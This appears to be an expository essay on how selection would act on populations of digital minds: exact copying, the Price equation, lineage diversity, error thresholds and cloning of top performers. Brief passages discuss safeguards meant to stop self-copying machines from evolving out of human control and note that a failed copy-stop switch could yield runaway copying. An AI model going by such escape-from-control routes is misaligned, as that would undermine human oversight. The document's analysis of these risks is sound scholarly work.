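# Selection among digital minds: exact copying, merging and designed variation

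## Digital minds and what selection needs

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Engineers would make some digital minds, called emulations, by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it on a computer. An emulation would have that person's memories and mental habits. Other digital minds would be artificial systems built without copying anyone's brain. Emulations are still hypothetical. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects cheap ones within perhaps a century. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) allow that digital minds of some kind might already exist to a very limited extent.

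Natural selection works the same way on digital minds whether or not they are conscious, because it depends on how many copies each kind of mind leaves. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think a sufficiently faithful brain emulation would be conscious and find the case of present AI systems unclear.

Animals reproduce slowly, mix their genes with a partner's, make copying errors, and have almost no say in what their offspring inherit. Software could escape all of these limits. Five features matter most for selection:

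- Exact copying gives the new mind every memory and habit that the original had at that moment. A bacterium that splits in two comes nearest, though it miscopies its DNA now and then.
- Bulk cloning lets an owner pick the best performer at some job and run a million copies of it. Fruit growers do this slowly when they graft cuttings from one good apple tree onto thousands of rootstocks.
- Merging combines two or more whole minds into one. Sex is the obvious comparison, but the parents survive it; a closer case is the fusion of fungal colonies, which Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, describes, where genetically different nuclei end up sharing one cell body.
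- Module sharing passes a separable part, such as a skill or a memory store, between minds that are not parent and offspring. Bacteria do the same with genes, and biologists call it horizontal gene transfer.
- Designed variation consists of differences between parent and offspring that some agent chose because of their expected effects. Animal breeding is the nearest thing in nature, except that a breeder picks among differences that chance has supplied.

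Some of these features are more certain than others. Shulman and Bostrom count the ease and speed of exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, so the ability to be copied more or less follows from the definition of a digital mind. Merging, module sharing and redesign require someone to understand how the parts of a mind fit together. Hanson assumes that people will continue to understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks. If he is right, people could copy emulations for a long time before they could usefully redesign them, and the last three features would be found mainly in artificial systems.

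### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population must vary. The variants must differ in how much they reproduce. And offspring must tend to resemble their parents, which is called heredity.

In 1970 Lewontin stated the heredity condition in terms of fitness itself, requiring that parents who reproduce a lot have offspring who do too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers Lewontin's later wording, which requires only that traits pass from parent to offspring. He points out that if tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on.

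Lewontin's conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so copying a file can meet them as well as copying DNA can. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster, so selection among digital minds could begin while hardware was plentiful. The variation doesn't have to be random either. Godfrey-Smith notes that selection can act on variation already directed towards what works, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

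Things that reproduce and compete will not necessarily evolve, because selection also needs traits to be passed on faithfully enough for changes to accumulate. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with corporations, which compete for limited resources, sometimes die, and sometimes create spin-offs. Much of a corporation's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot be duplicated for a spin-off. If descendants hardly resemble their ancestors after four generations, selection can never accumulate more than about four generations' worth of change. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms and so makes the survivors look competent, but that alone does not make later firms better, just as the loss of stars that explode young does not make future stars last longer.

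Yudkowsky lists more requirements than Lewontin does: substantial variation in both traits and reproduction, a persistent correlation between the two, high-fidelity heredity over many generations, and frequent births that replace a good part of the population, all sustained through many repetitions. Digital minds would easily meet some of these. File copying supplies the heredity. On turnover, Shulman and Bostrom point out that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a full-grown copy of the newest edition. Digital minds might not vary enough, however, and Yudkowsky argues that replicators copied without error would barely evolve.

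His list, though, covers what evolution needs to build complex adaptations, and a population can lose variety with much less. Selection can reduce a thousand different minds to a handful of kinds just by removing the others, even if no new kinds appear.

All three of Lewontin's conditions can hold without the population changing. Godfrey-Smith gives a table of twelve individuals, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. The rich have more offspring, and the offspring resemble their parents, but some are a little poorer than their parents. The next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last. Explaining this requires separating the effect of selection from the changes between parent and offspring.

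### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an exact way to make that separation. Take a population of several types of mind and follow it through one copying round, a cycle in which minds make copies and compete for places. The symbols are these:

- qᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i at the start of the round.
- zᵢ is the value of some trait in type i, and z̄ is the population's average.
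- wᵢ is the fitness of type i: the number of minds at the end of the round for each mind of type i at the start. The average over the population is w̄, and wᵢ/w̄ is fitness relative to the rest.
- Δzᵢ is the average trait among the descendants of type i, minus zᵢ.
- Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when minds with more of the trait leave more descendants.
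- E stands for an average over the starting population.

The change in the average trait, Δz̄, is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few lines. By the end of the round, the descendants of type i make up a share qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The new average is the sum of qᵢ′ × (zᵢ + Δzᵢ), and the old one is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. The difference between them is the sum of (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ, where only the shares change, plus the sum of qᵢ′Δzᵢ, where only the traits change. Rewriting these sums as a covariance and an average gives the equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two parts selection and transmission.

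A digital mind can copy itself and keep running, so a measure of its fitness should count survival as well as copies. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so a mind that survives the round without making a copy scores 1. The speed of reproduction also matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both split into two offspring, one every day and the other every two days. Each parent leaves two offspring, but the populations grow by factors of 2 and about 1.41 a day. Fitness measured per round reflects this difference.

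Now suppose that, of 100 minds, 75 are slow and complete 10 tasks an hour (z = 10), while 25 are quick and complete 14 (z = 14), so the average is 11. During the round, each slow mind survives and makes no copy (w = 1), and each quick mind survives and makes one exact copy (w = 2). There are then 75 slow minds and 50 quick ones, and w̄ = 1.25. The average of w × z is 0.75 × 1 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 × 14 = 14.5. Subtracting 1.25 × 11 = 13.75 gives a covariance of 0.75, and dividing by 1.25 gives a selection term of 0.6. Because the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero. The average therefore rises from 11 to 11.6, which matches the direct calculation (75 × 10 + 50 × 14)/125.

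If the owner instead installs a checking routine in every quick mind, old and new, and it slows each of them by 1.5 tasks an hour, the transmission term becomes 0.25 × 2 × (−1.5)/1.25 = −0.6, and the average stays at 11. Selection is as strong as before, but the redesign cancels it. The same thing happens in Brandon's example. If the owner instead upgrades every mind by one task an hour, transmission adds 1, the average rises by 1.6, and selection accounts for well under half of the gain.

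The five features affect different parts of the equation. Exact copying sets the transmission term to zero, and designed variation and module sharing also affect that term. Bulk cloning raises w for whichever type the owner favours. Merging gives one descendant several ancestors. Frank's version of the equation handles this by assigning a fraction of the descendant to each ancestor, so a mind merged from two others might count half towards each.

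The equation cannot forecast, because it is an identity, true by definition of whatever happened. Critics have likened it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone learning the game does need to be told this, and that the equation is useful as a definition of selection rather than a prediction. Predicting the next round still requires the new shares and the new fitnesses.

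The covariance also doesn't show whether a trait caused the differences in copying. If the quick minds happen to be fond of Bach, fondness for Bach will spread along with speed. Godfrey-Smith would say that only speed evolves by natural selection here, because only differences in speed caused the differences in copying. This sort of hitchhiking should be very common among digital minds, because copying a whole mind copies all of its traits, including those that didn't contribute to its success.

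### Counting lineages

An average can stay put while a population loses nearly all its variety, so the Price equation needs a companion that measures variety directly. The unit to count is the lineage: a digital mind together with everything that anyone copies or designs from it. (A clan is narrower. It consists of all the copies that descend from one original mind, considered as a group.)

Simply counting lineages would give a tiny one the same weight as a huge one. The effective number of lineages corrects for this. Take each lineage's share of the population, square it, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

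effective number = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The sum of squares is the chance that two minds drawn at random, with replacement, belong to the same lineage. When all lineages are the same size, the effective number is just the number of lineages. Ecologists know it as the inverse Simpson index. Here are three populations of a million minds each:

| How the million minds divide up | Lineages present | Effective number |
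|---|---|---|
| Four lineages of 250,000 | 4 | 4 |
| One lineage of 900,000, with 999 others sharing the remaining 100,000 equally | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| One lineage of 500,000, plus 500,000 minds with no relatives | 500,001 | about 4 |

All three populations have many individuals but few effective lineages. The last is unusual because its half a million unique minds add almost nothing to the effective number. That number is a reasonable measure of how alike two minds that meet are likely to be, but it is less suited to measuring what the population could still draw on after a disaster, so the plain count of lineages is also worth having.

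A clonal monoculture is a population in which nearly all minds are copies of one original, so the effective number of lineages is close to one. If a single lineage holds 99% of the places, the effective number is about 1.02 however the rest are divided. An effective number close to one does not guarantee a clonal monoculture, though, because a lineage includes redesigned descendants as well as copies. Minds descended from one ancestor could still differ a great deal.

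### A thousand lineages

A standard case makes the five features easier to compare. It has 1,000 lineages of equal size, so the effective number is also 1,000. Their growth rates per copying round follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. About two thirds of the lineages therefore grow within a point of the average rate, and the fastest typically exceeds it by a little over three points. Copies are exact, each lineage keeps its growth rate from round to round, and lineages don't merge or borrow from each other. The number of places is fixed, so a lineage can increase its share only at the expense of the others.

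One round of selection changes very little. If the trait is growth rate and average growth is zero, the selection term is the variance of w, 0.01² = 0.0001, so the average growth rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point. The effective number falls from 1,000 to about 999.9. But the differences compound, so a lineage that grows one percentage point faster than average doubles relative to an average lineage in about 70 rounds, and rounds could be short. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to go through, in a fraction of a human lifetime, population changes that would take humans several centuries.

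Much depends on the assumption that growth rates persist. If each round set new rates at random, the shares would diverge much more slowly, and the current leader would have no particular advantage in later rounds.

Hanson forecasts a fairly concentrated outcome for emulations, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive clans. Bostrom and Shulman worry that unregulated evolution would select whatever reproduces best in the very short run, regardless of what existing governments and electorates value. But the technology that lets an owner fill a data centre with copies of one mind also lets people store rare minds, pass a useful skill to a lineage that is falling behind, or design a new kind of mind. Do exact copying, bulk cloning, merging, module sharing and designed variation together hasten convergence on a few clones, or do they make variety easier to keep?

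## Copying without error

One claim about exact copying is that it stops evolution, because a population that never makes a copying mistake never produces anything new. Another is that it helps successful kinds of mind already in the population spread faster, because every copy of a successful mind keeps whatever made that mind successful. The two claims are easy to confuse, but both can be true, because existing kinds can become more or less common without new ones appearing.

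### Replicators that cannot evolve

Much of the writing on exact copying comes from people who wanted to prevent evolution because they worried that self-copying molecular machines might evolve out of human control. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, drew up guidelines after a workshop in 1999. One of them is that a device carrying its own building instructions should encrypt them so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". With the right kind of encryption, changing one bit of the stored file scrambles the whole decrypted version. Evolution works mostly through small changes, but here every error turns the instructions into nonsense, so the damaged device leaves no working offspring.

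*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes two further safeguards. The first is to use a checksum (a short number calculated from a file) as an activation key. If the number doesn't match, construction halts or the device destroys itself. The second, meant to keep machines from evolving, is to store the instructions as a blueprint (a list of parts and where they go) instead of a recipe (a series of steps). The mathematician John von Neumann preferred recipes for his self-reproducing automata because he wanted machines that could evolve. In a recipe, a change to an early step can reshape the whole machine while a change to a late one makes a fine adjustment, so mutations come in many sizes.

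They also borrow a distinction from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Replicators that multiply, pass on their traits and sometimes vary are "units of evolution", while those that never vary are only "units of selection". Freitas and Merkle conclude that units of selection cannot evolve by natural selection. These replicators lack variability, the capacity to produce new variants, but a population of them can still contain plenty of variation, meaning existing differences. Freitas and Merkle could ignore this because they had in mind machines that all share one design, whereas digital minds would probably start out different from one another.

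In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky looks for ways around the encryption proposal. Even with perfect instructions, a device could pass on a fault that lies outside them. For example, a robot arm might fail to grip one carbon atom while building its offspring's arm, and the missing atom could make the new arm fail in the same way. He calls such faults prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. They are heritable, but selection on them would be weak because they would hardly affect reproduction. His example is a device that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The faster type would need about 100 million rounds of copying, or more than 3,000 years, to double its numbers relative to the slower one. The devices would run out of material long before that, since fewer than 200 doublings would turn one device into as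 many devices as the solar system has atoms. Unless old devices died, reproduction would then stop, and so would selection.

This is a good argument that such machines would not build up complex adaptations, but it is less reassuring about single faults. If the switch meant to stop a replicator from copying itself fails, and its offspring inherit the fault, one step of selection is enough to produce runaway copying.

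The engineers also count on brittleness. A random change usually breaks a designed machine, whereas organisms descend from a long line of ancestors that survived small changes. Digital minds may be less brittle than nanodevices. An emulation would copy an evolved brain, and brains tolerate a good deal of minor damage. Artificial networks can be tolerant too. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes experiments in which neural networks copied themselves with mutations. Many of the mutations were lethal, but many others had little or no effect, much as in yeast and viruses. So the makers of digital minds would have to catch copying errors, because they couldn't rely on the errors being fatal.

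### Sorting what is already there

Without mutation, a lineage that starts with share p(0) and grows at rate f reaches a size proportional to p(0) × e^(ft) after t rounds. Its new share is that size divided by the total size of all lineages.

Average fitness rises as this happens. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published the rule in 1930 as the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it from the Price equation by taking fitness itself as the trait and removing mutation, which leaves

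change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls. It rises until the variance is gone and every mind has the highest fitness present at the start. Selection of this kind cannot produce a mind fitter than the fittest original mind.

In the standard case of 1,000 equal lineages, growth rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ = 0.01. Averaging e^(ft) over a bell curve centred on zero gives e^(σ²t²/2), and averaging its square, e^(2ft), gives e^(2σ²t²). The sum of the squared shares is the second average divided by N times the square of the first, which comes to e^(σ²t²)/N. The effective number of lineages is therefore roughly

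N × e^(−σ²t²)

The exponent contains the square of the time, so the loss starts slowly and then accelerates. The formula gives about 370 effective lineages after 100 rounds and about 105 after 150 rounds.

The formula treats the bell curve as if it had no end, though, and a real set of 1,000 lineages has a fastest member. Once a few lineages near the top hold much of the population, the approximation fails, and eventually it gives less than one lineage, which is impossible. A direct calculation, with the 1,000 growth rates spaced along the bell curve by rank, gives a slower decline:

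| Rounds | Effective number, by the formula | Effective number, by direct sum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 780 | 780 |
| 100 | 370 | 390 |
| 150 | 105 | 145 |
| 200 | 18 | about 50 |
| 300 | 0.1 | about 11 |

The later figures in the last column depend heavily on how far the fastest lineage is ahead of the second, which is a matter of luck. But even by the direct sum, only about 1% of the original effective number remains after 300 rounds.

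Selection can sort the population in a few hundred rounds only if copying preserves growth rates almost perfectly. If heredity failed completely, so that every lineage drew a new growth rate at random each round, good and bad rounds would mostly cancel. The exponent would be σ²t instead of σ²t², and the effective number would still be about 990 after 100 rounds. It would take 10,000 rounds to fall to 370. If each lineage kept half of its departure from the average each round, the effective number after 100 rounds would be about 970.

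Bacteria already copy their genes accurately enough for selection to work at close to this speed, so digital copying would differ little from bacterial reproduction in this respect. It would differ much more from human reproduction. A brilliant engineer's children get half of the engineer's genes, in a new combination with the other parent's, and none of the engineer's training, while copies of a brilliant digital engineer would get all of the original's traits and training.

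### How exact is exact?

Inaccurate copying limits how much information a population can hold on to. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit, now known as the error threshold, in the 1970s. Suppose the best type makes A copies for every one that its rivals make. Its genome has L units, and each copying gets any given unit wrong with probability u. A whole copy then comes out perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). The best type can hold its place only if A × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, so the longest genome it can maintain is about

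L = ln(A)/u

Beyond that length the best type dissolves into a cloud of its own mutants, although it still copies itself faster than anything else. (The derivation assumes that errors never help and never reverse themselves.)

If a type copies twice as fast as its rivals, ln(A) is 0.69. According to *Determinants of Virus Variation, Evolution, and Host Adaptation*, RNA viruses make between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ errors per base in each cell they infect, and DNA viruses make about a hundredth as many. An RNA virus with the highest error rate could therefore maintain only about 6,900 bases, while a DNA virus with the lowest could maintain 69 million. DNA microbes generally stay well below the limit. *Genome-Wide Estimation of the Spontaneous Mutation Rate of Human Adenovirus 5* gives a typical figure for them of 0.003 mutations per genome per copying, so about 997 copies in 1,000 are perfect.

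Being digital isn't enough to make copying exact when a file is very large. Suppose a digital mind is stored in 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, a round number chosen for illustration. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben plan self-replicating machines for the Moon and want to stop them evolving. They report that space systems routinely get error rates down to 10⁻⁹ per bit. At that rate, each copy of the mind would contain a million errors. Even at 10⁻¹⁵, the rate they want, there would be one error per copy on average, and the longest file that a type with a twofold advantage could maintain would be 6.9 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is too short for this mind.

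Error checking makes the copy exact. Suppose the sending computer divides the file into a billion blocks of a million bits and attaches a 256-bit checksum to each. At 10⁻⁹ errors per bit, about one block in 1,000 arrives damaged. The receiving computer recalculates the checksums, finds the million or so that don't match, and requests those blocks again. A randomly damaged block has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of matching its checksum by accident, so the expected number of undetected errors is about 10⁻⁷¹ per copy, too few for any population of minds to ever make enough copies to see one. Resending the damaged blocks increases the data sent by 0.1%, and the checksums add even less.

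Error-correcting codes add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair damage itself. Ellery and Eiben point out that the resources these codes need grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially, but they allow that high enough fidelity may have slowed evolution rather than halted it. The more practical worry is that a checksum only compares a copy with its source. If a faulty memory chip or a software bug alters the source before anyone calculates the checksum, every copy will carry the alteration.

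### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, where each point is a possible genome and its height is that genome's fitness. A genome on a narrow peak copies itself quickly, but most mutations make its offspring much less fit. A genome on a broad, low plateau copies itself more slowly, but its offspring mostly still work. When mutations are common enough, genomes on the plateau outcompete those on the peak, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

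In 2001 Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues tested the idea in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They took 40 different ancestors and founded two populations from each, identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart at the high rate. They then made these 12 pairs compete directly at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the winner switched from the faster program to the slower one as the mutation rate rose.

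Suppose a fast type makes 1.5 copies for each copy the slow type makes, but 80% of mutations kill the fast type's offspring and only 30% kill the slow type's. With U mutations per copy on average, the fast type grows at a rate proportional to 1.5 × e^(−0.8U), and the slow type at a rate proportional to e^(−0.3U). The two rates are equal when U is about 0.81, and the slow type wins only when U is higher than that. When copying is exact, U is 0 and both exponential factors equal 1, so the fast type grows 1.5 times as fast as the slow type.

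So the protection that slower, more robust types enjoy in nature disappears when copying is exact. Similarly, Harris's formula for the long-run growth of a population on a smooth fitness peak does not depend on the peak's width when the mutation rate is zero. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* points out that robustness to mutation is a component of fitness, just as copying speed is. Exact copying makes that robustness worthless. Among digital minds, this would remove one way a slow type can outlast a fast one, and so one source of variety.

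Exact copying removes only the advantage of being robust against copying errors. A mind that keeps working when its hardware fails or its job changes could still leave more copies than a faster but more fragile rival, if such failures and changes are frequent enough.

### Why accurate copiers usually win

Selection might preserve exact copying, or a less accurate lineage might outcompete the others by finding improvements by chance. Population geneticists study this question with modifier genes, which change the mutation rate and have no other effect on fitness. They have found that in a large population near equilibrium, in a constant environment, a modifier that lowers mutation spreads, a result called the reduction principle. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* credits the principle to Marcus Feldman, Uri Liberman and colleagues, and adds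 that the only mutation rate no rival can invade is the lowest possible, typically zero.

Near an equilibrium, the population is already well adapted, so nearly every mutation that affects fitness is harmful. The fittest types persist only by producing enough undamaged offspring to make up for the damaged ones, so a lineage with fewer copying errors has an advantage. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* (2009) proves that a modifier that eliminates all mutation can gain at most the ratio of the highest fitness in the population to the average. If copies have an average of 0.5 fatal mutations each, then e^(−0.5), or 61%, survive, and an exact copier gains a factor of up to 1.65 per round, far more than any difference in growth rate in the standard case.

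Selection can make copying more accurate than is good for the population. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found that, of the fixed mutation rates they tested, about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation gave Avida programs the highest fitness after about 15,000 generations. When the rate itself could evolve, it settled far below that, even in populations that started above it, and those populations ended up much less fit than populations held at the optimum. The researchers then put programs with the optimal rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that did not mutate. The exact copiers drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs.

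Higher mutation rates do spread in some conditions, such as new or changing environments, where improvements are easier to find. A mutation that raises the error rate can spread along with a useful mutation it helped produce. How long a population has to wait for an improvement seems to matter most. Clune and colleagues built a simple landscape in which the better peak lay across a valley of low fitness. When all programs started on the lower peak, those with a mutation rate a quarter of the optimum beat the optimal type in 24 of 250 contests. When one program of the optimal type started on the far side of the valley, so there was no wait, the low-mutation type won none. On landscapes with no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved to near the optimum.

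Digital minds would seldom resemble those error-prone programs. Copying accurately takes almost no extra effort, and an owner who copies a mind because it does its job well has no reason to want the copy to differ. Anyone who does want a different mind can search for one deliberately, which is likely to be quicker than waiting for a useful copying error. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their own successors, a guaranteed chance of making an exact, "locked" copy is one of the conditions under which fitness reaches its maximum.

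### Loss by chance

Lineages can also disappear when none has any advantage. Suppose there are N places, and each round fills every place with a copy of a mind drawn at random from the round before. Some minds leave several copies and some leave none. Any two minds have the same parent with probability 1/N. If the whole population traces back to k separate ancestors, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of ancestors, so it takes an average of about 2N/(k(k − 1)) rounds, going further back, to reach a round where two of them share a parent. Adding up these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives 2N × (1 − 1/N), or nearly 2N. After about 2N rounds on average, then, every mind in the population descends from a single original mind.

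With 1,000 places that takes about 2,000 rounds, and with a million places about two million. In a large population whose lineages differ persistently in growth, selection eliminates most lineages long before chance could. Chance matters more for rare minds, including good ones. A single mind with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of eventually taking over, as Yudkowsky notes for genes. Otherwise it usually disappears within a few rounds, before it has enough copies to make chance extinction unlikely.

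Biological populations also lose types by chance, but mutation keeps supplying new ones. If the types don't differ in fitness, a standard result is that their effective number settles at about 1 + 2Nμ, where N is the population size and μ is the number of mutations per genome per copying. For a million microbes with the typical rate of 0.003, that is about 6,000. Many of these types would differ by only a letter or two of DNA, so the figure overstates the useful variety. With exact copying, μ is zero, so the effective number settles at one and copying never restores the lost types.

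Digital minds can limit the random loss of lineages in some ways that microbes can't. A mind that doesn't age can stay in its place, and a population loses lineages more slowly when half of its places are refilled each round than when all of them are. An owner can stop the random loss altogether by replacing every deleted mind with a copy from the same lineage, and an archive could restore a lineage that had died out.

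### Copies that learn

So far the minds have been files that don't change between copyings. Minds that learn are harder to fit this description. Suppose an owner makes two exact copies of a mind that completes 10 tasks an hour. The first copy spends a month working out a better method and reaches 14. The second studies something that doesn't help with the work and stays at 10. The owner then replaces both copies with four new minds, three copied from the first and one from the second, and each starts with everything its parent had learned.

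Average output has risen from 10 to 13 without any copying error. If the change is measured from the start of the month, when the two minds were identical, selection had no variation to act on, so the Price equation assigns all three points to transmission. If it is measured from the end of the month, when the minds differ and the average is already 12, the equation assigns the remaining point to selection and nothing to transmission. Both accounts are correct. Learning raised the average by two points and made the minds differ, and selection on that difference raised it by one more.

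Exact copying therefore stops evolution only if minds also stop changing between copyings. The engineers who wanted to prevent evolution saw this. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator less safe if it can learn from its surroundings or pass a versatile memory on to its offspring. Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the connection strengths in their machines' neural circuits so that the machines cannot learn once they are built, though they concede that the circuits need some adjustment for manufacturing differences. A ban on learning might be tolerable in a lunar mining robot, but it would prevent a digital mind from doing much of the work people would want it to do.

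Learned differences resemble Yudkowsky's prions because both are heritable changes that don't come from errors in copying the original instructions. He could dismiss prions because they would change a nanodevice's copying rate by only one part in 100 million. In the example, a month of learning can change a worker's output by 40%, and an exact copy inherits the whole gain. His argument holds for nanodevices with fixed instructions but doesn't apply to minds that learn and are then copied as they are. Such minds could meet every condition on his list, including faithful inheritance over many generations, provided later learning doesn't overwrite what earlier minds had worked out.

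Learning makes copies differ in some ways, but they still share whatever it leaves unchanged. Two copies of one mathematician might become a geometer and a tax lawyer and keep the same temper and blind spots. They would still count as one lineage.

The amount of this new variety that selection can act on depends on which version of a mind people copy. An owner who restarts every worker from the same stored file each morning gets accurate copies, but they inherit nothing learned since the file was saved. If the owner instead copies whichever worker did best the day before, that worker's new skills spread, along with everything else it picked up.

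## Cloning the best performers

An owner who copies whichever worker did best the day before is practising what animal breeders call truncation selection. The breeder ranks the candidates by some score, keeps a fixed fraction from the top, and breeds the whole next generation from them. With digital minds the offspring are exact copies, so the owner fills every place with the winner itself.

In the standard case of 1,000 lineages, a small lead had a small effect because a lineage gained share only as fast as it outgrew the rest. Under truncation selection, a mind that barely makes the cut gets as many copies as one that easily beats all the others, and a mind that barely misses it gets none.

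This makes selection much faster. A lineage that starts as one mind in a thousand and grows 1% faster per round than the others takes about 1,150 rounds to hold 99% of the places, because the ratio of its members to everyone else rises by only 1% a round and has to go from 1 to 999 to 99 to 1. The first 470 rounds only bring it up to a tenth of the population. If the owner instead keeps the top tenth of the thousand each round and turns each survivor into ten, a lineage that always scores best grows from one mind to 10, then 100, then all 1,000 in three rounds.

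In the Price equation, fitness is now 10 for the survivors and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is 9, compared with 0.0001 in the standard case. If scores follow a bell curve, one round of cloning from the top tenth raises the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations, while a round in the standard case raises average growth by 0.01 standard deviations. A round of cloning may take longer, though, because the owner has to score every mind before copying any. If the test is a year's work, three rounds take three years.

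In his review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming vacancies by copying one very smart, hard-working programmer a thousand times. This is a single round of truncation selection in which only one mind is selected.

### Takeover time

Programmers who use evolution as a search method have studied the same problem. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as timetables or wing shapes. It scores them, copies the better ones and alters the copies. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb compared several ways of choosing what to copy. They measured takeover time, the number of rounds it takes for a single copy of the best candidate to multiply until it fills all but one of the places in the population. They left out mutation and recombination to isolate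 the effect of selection, so their results apply well to minds that copy exactly.

One common scheme is the tournament. To fill each place, the program draws s candidates at random and copies the best of them. A place goes to something other than the overall best only if all s draws missed it. So if inferior candidates hold a share y of the population in one round, they hold y^s in the next, and after t rounds they hold their original share raised to the power s^t. With N places, that share starts at 1 − 1/N and has to fall to 1/N. This happens when s^t is about N × ln(N), which gives

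t = (ln(N) + ln(ln(N)))/ln(s)

Truncation selection is simpler. If each survivor gets s copies, the best lineage multiplies by s every round and takes over in ln(N)/ln(s) rounds.

Copying in proportion to score is the method closest to ordinary differential growth, and it is far slower. If the scores of N candidates are evenly spaced from zero up to the best, takeover needs about N × ln(N) rounds. With a thousand candidates, the best one scores only a tenth of a percent more than the runner-up, so it outgrows the runner-up by that much per round.

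| How the owner chooses | Rounds to take over 1,000 places | Rounds to take over a million places |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in proportion to score | about 6,900 | about 14 million |
| Best of two drawn at random | about 13 | about 24 |
| Best of ten drawn at random | about 4 | about 7 |
| Top half, two copies each | 10 | 20 |
| Top tenth, ten copies each | 3 | 6 |

For tournaments and truncation, size gives hardly any protection. A population of a trillion minds would last only 12 rounds of tenfold copying.

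Real employers would probably fall between these schemes. Customers who each try two or three workers and keep the best one are running small tournaments, but long contracts and habit would slow selection. Hanson told Gizmodo that the ease of copying would make an economy of emulations much more competitive, and that small gains in efficiency would cause larger displacements.

### Premature convergence

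Fast takeover is useful only if the mind that is best now will still be the best later. Genetic algorithms often converge prematurely, meaning that the population becomes uniform before it has found the best solution. These programs make new candidates largely by combining pieces of old ones, and combining two identical candidates gives the same candidate again. Once a mediocre solution has taken over, the program must rely almost entirely on random mutation to improve on it.

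A population of exact copies has no mutation. Its members can learn, but an owner who clones too eagerly may delete the minds that would have learned most. Suppose mind A has the top score, 80, and has stopped improving, while mind B scores 70 and gains two points a round. B would match A's score after five rounds and then pass it. But if the owner clones the top tenth each round, A's copies will have replaced every other mind, including B, after three rounds. If each point of lead instead added 0.1% to growth per round, B would fall only about 3% behind A in numbers before its score overtook A's.

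Current performance is the wrong thing to select on when some minds are still improving, even if the test measures it perfectly, as the owner's does in this example. Programmers have ways to prevent premature convergence, many of which protect some lower-scoring candidates from elimination.

### The lucky winner

Most tests are less than perfect. A mind's score on any one occasion is part ability and part luck, such as an easy batch of cases or a lenient customer. The top scorer out of a thousand has probably had both. To correct for this, the owner needs to know the test's reliability, r, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, then

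expected true lead = r × observed lead

with both leads measured from the average.

Suppose r is 0.5, so that luck varies as much as ability does, and the owner tests one mind from each of 1,000 lineages. The top score will typically be about 4.6 standard deviations of ability above the average, but the top scorer's expected ability is only 2.3 standard deviations above average, roughly that of the eleventh-best lineage. The best lineage is about 3.2 standard deviations above average in ability, but it has about an 8% chance of scoring outside the top tenth. Because it has only one member so far, it would go extinct if it missed the cut.

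Cattle breeders reduce this kind of error by testing a bull's daughters, but each daughter has only half his genes. The owner of a digital mind can run 30 exact copies through the test and average their scores. The reliability of an average over n copies is

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. With 30 copies, a reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.97, and the top scorer's expected true lead rises from 2.3 units to 3.2, nearly that of the best lineage.

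The economist Bryan Caplan expects employers of emulations to test a few dozen copies of a mind, with survival depending on the results, to learn how good that mind is. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, objects that the results would be informative only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay that way for long periods of the emulations' subjective time. If emulations run about a thousand times faster than humans, they experience nearly three years between an owner's daily checks.

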